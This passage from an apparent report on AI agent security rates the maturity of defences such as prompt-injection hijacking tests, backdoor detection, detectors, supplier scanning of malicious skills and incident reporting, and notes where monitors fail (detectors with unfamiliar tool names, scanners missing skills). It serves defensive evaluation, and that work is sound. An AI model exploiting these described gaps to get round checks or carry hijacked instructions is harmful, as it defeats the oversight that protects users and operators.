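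| Method | Research | Applied | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | 1 | 1 | Researchers tried three methods on one company's system, and all three missed five categories of threat. OWASP and MITRE publish detailed catalogues, but without figures on how many agent teams use them. |
| Risk scoring | 1 | 1 | Raters usually put a threat in the same AIVSS band, which doesn't show that the ranking is right. AIVSS is still at version 0.8. |
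| Supplier checks | 1 | 2 | One scanner's precision was 93 per cent for one weakness and 17 per cent for another, and the number of malicious skills that scanners miss is unknown. Marketplaces scan skills, and tools for pinning and scanning packages are well established. |
| Backdoor detection | 1 | 0 | Probes did almost perfectly on backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves. The methods need access to the inside of the model. |
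| Hijacking tests | 2 | 2 | New attacks raised the success rate against one model from 11 to 81 per cent. Large developers publish results for new models, but with different attacks and numbers of attempts. |
| Authority tests | 1 | 1 | AISI's and OpenAI's tests ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Other companies have to write their own scenarios. |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | Stored records let investigators reconstruct several incidents, but these are individual cases. OpenTelemetry's common format is available but unfinished. |
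| Detectors | 2 | 2 | One detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent when tool names were unfamiliar. AI developers and cloud providers include detectors in their products. |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 1 | Nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. The CVE system covers some flaws in agents, but a database for AI vulnerabilities is only a proposal. |

These scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be one point higher or lower. Authority tests might deserve a 2 for applied maturity, since OpenAI cancelled a release because of them. Supplier checks combine methods of very different quality. Comparing a connector's hash with the approved one is almost error-free, but expert reviewers can disagree about whether a skill's instructions are malicious.

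Conventional security would score much better on applied maturity. The CVE system, dependency scanning and central logging are routine in many kinds of organisation. Its lead in research is less clear. Analysts using STRIDE on ordinary software also overlooked threats, and rival scoring systems for ordinary vulnerabilities agreed little better than chance. Companies could tolerate this partly because a patch usually removes a vulnerability whatever its score. A model may keep the same weakness through several updates, so a wrong estimate of its risk does more harm.

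Wider use alone would not raise the research scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asks CAISI to develop rigorous, repeatable ways to measure how well agents resist prompt injection and how reliably they work. It also calls for adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments. To raise the scores, companies would also have to agree on the conditions for hijacking tests, try detectors on real traffic, and state the number of runs in their incident reports.
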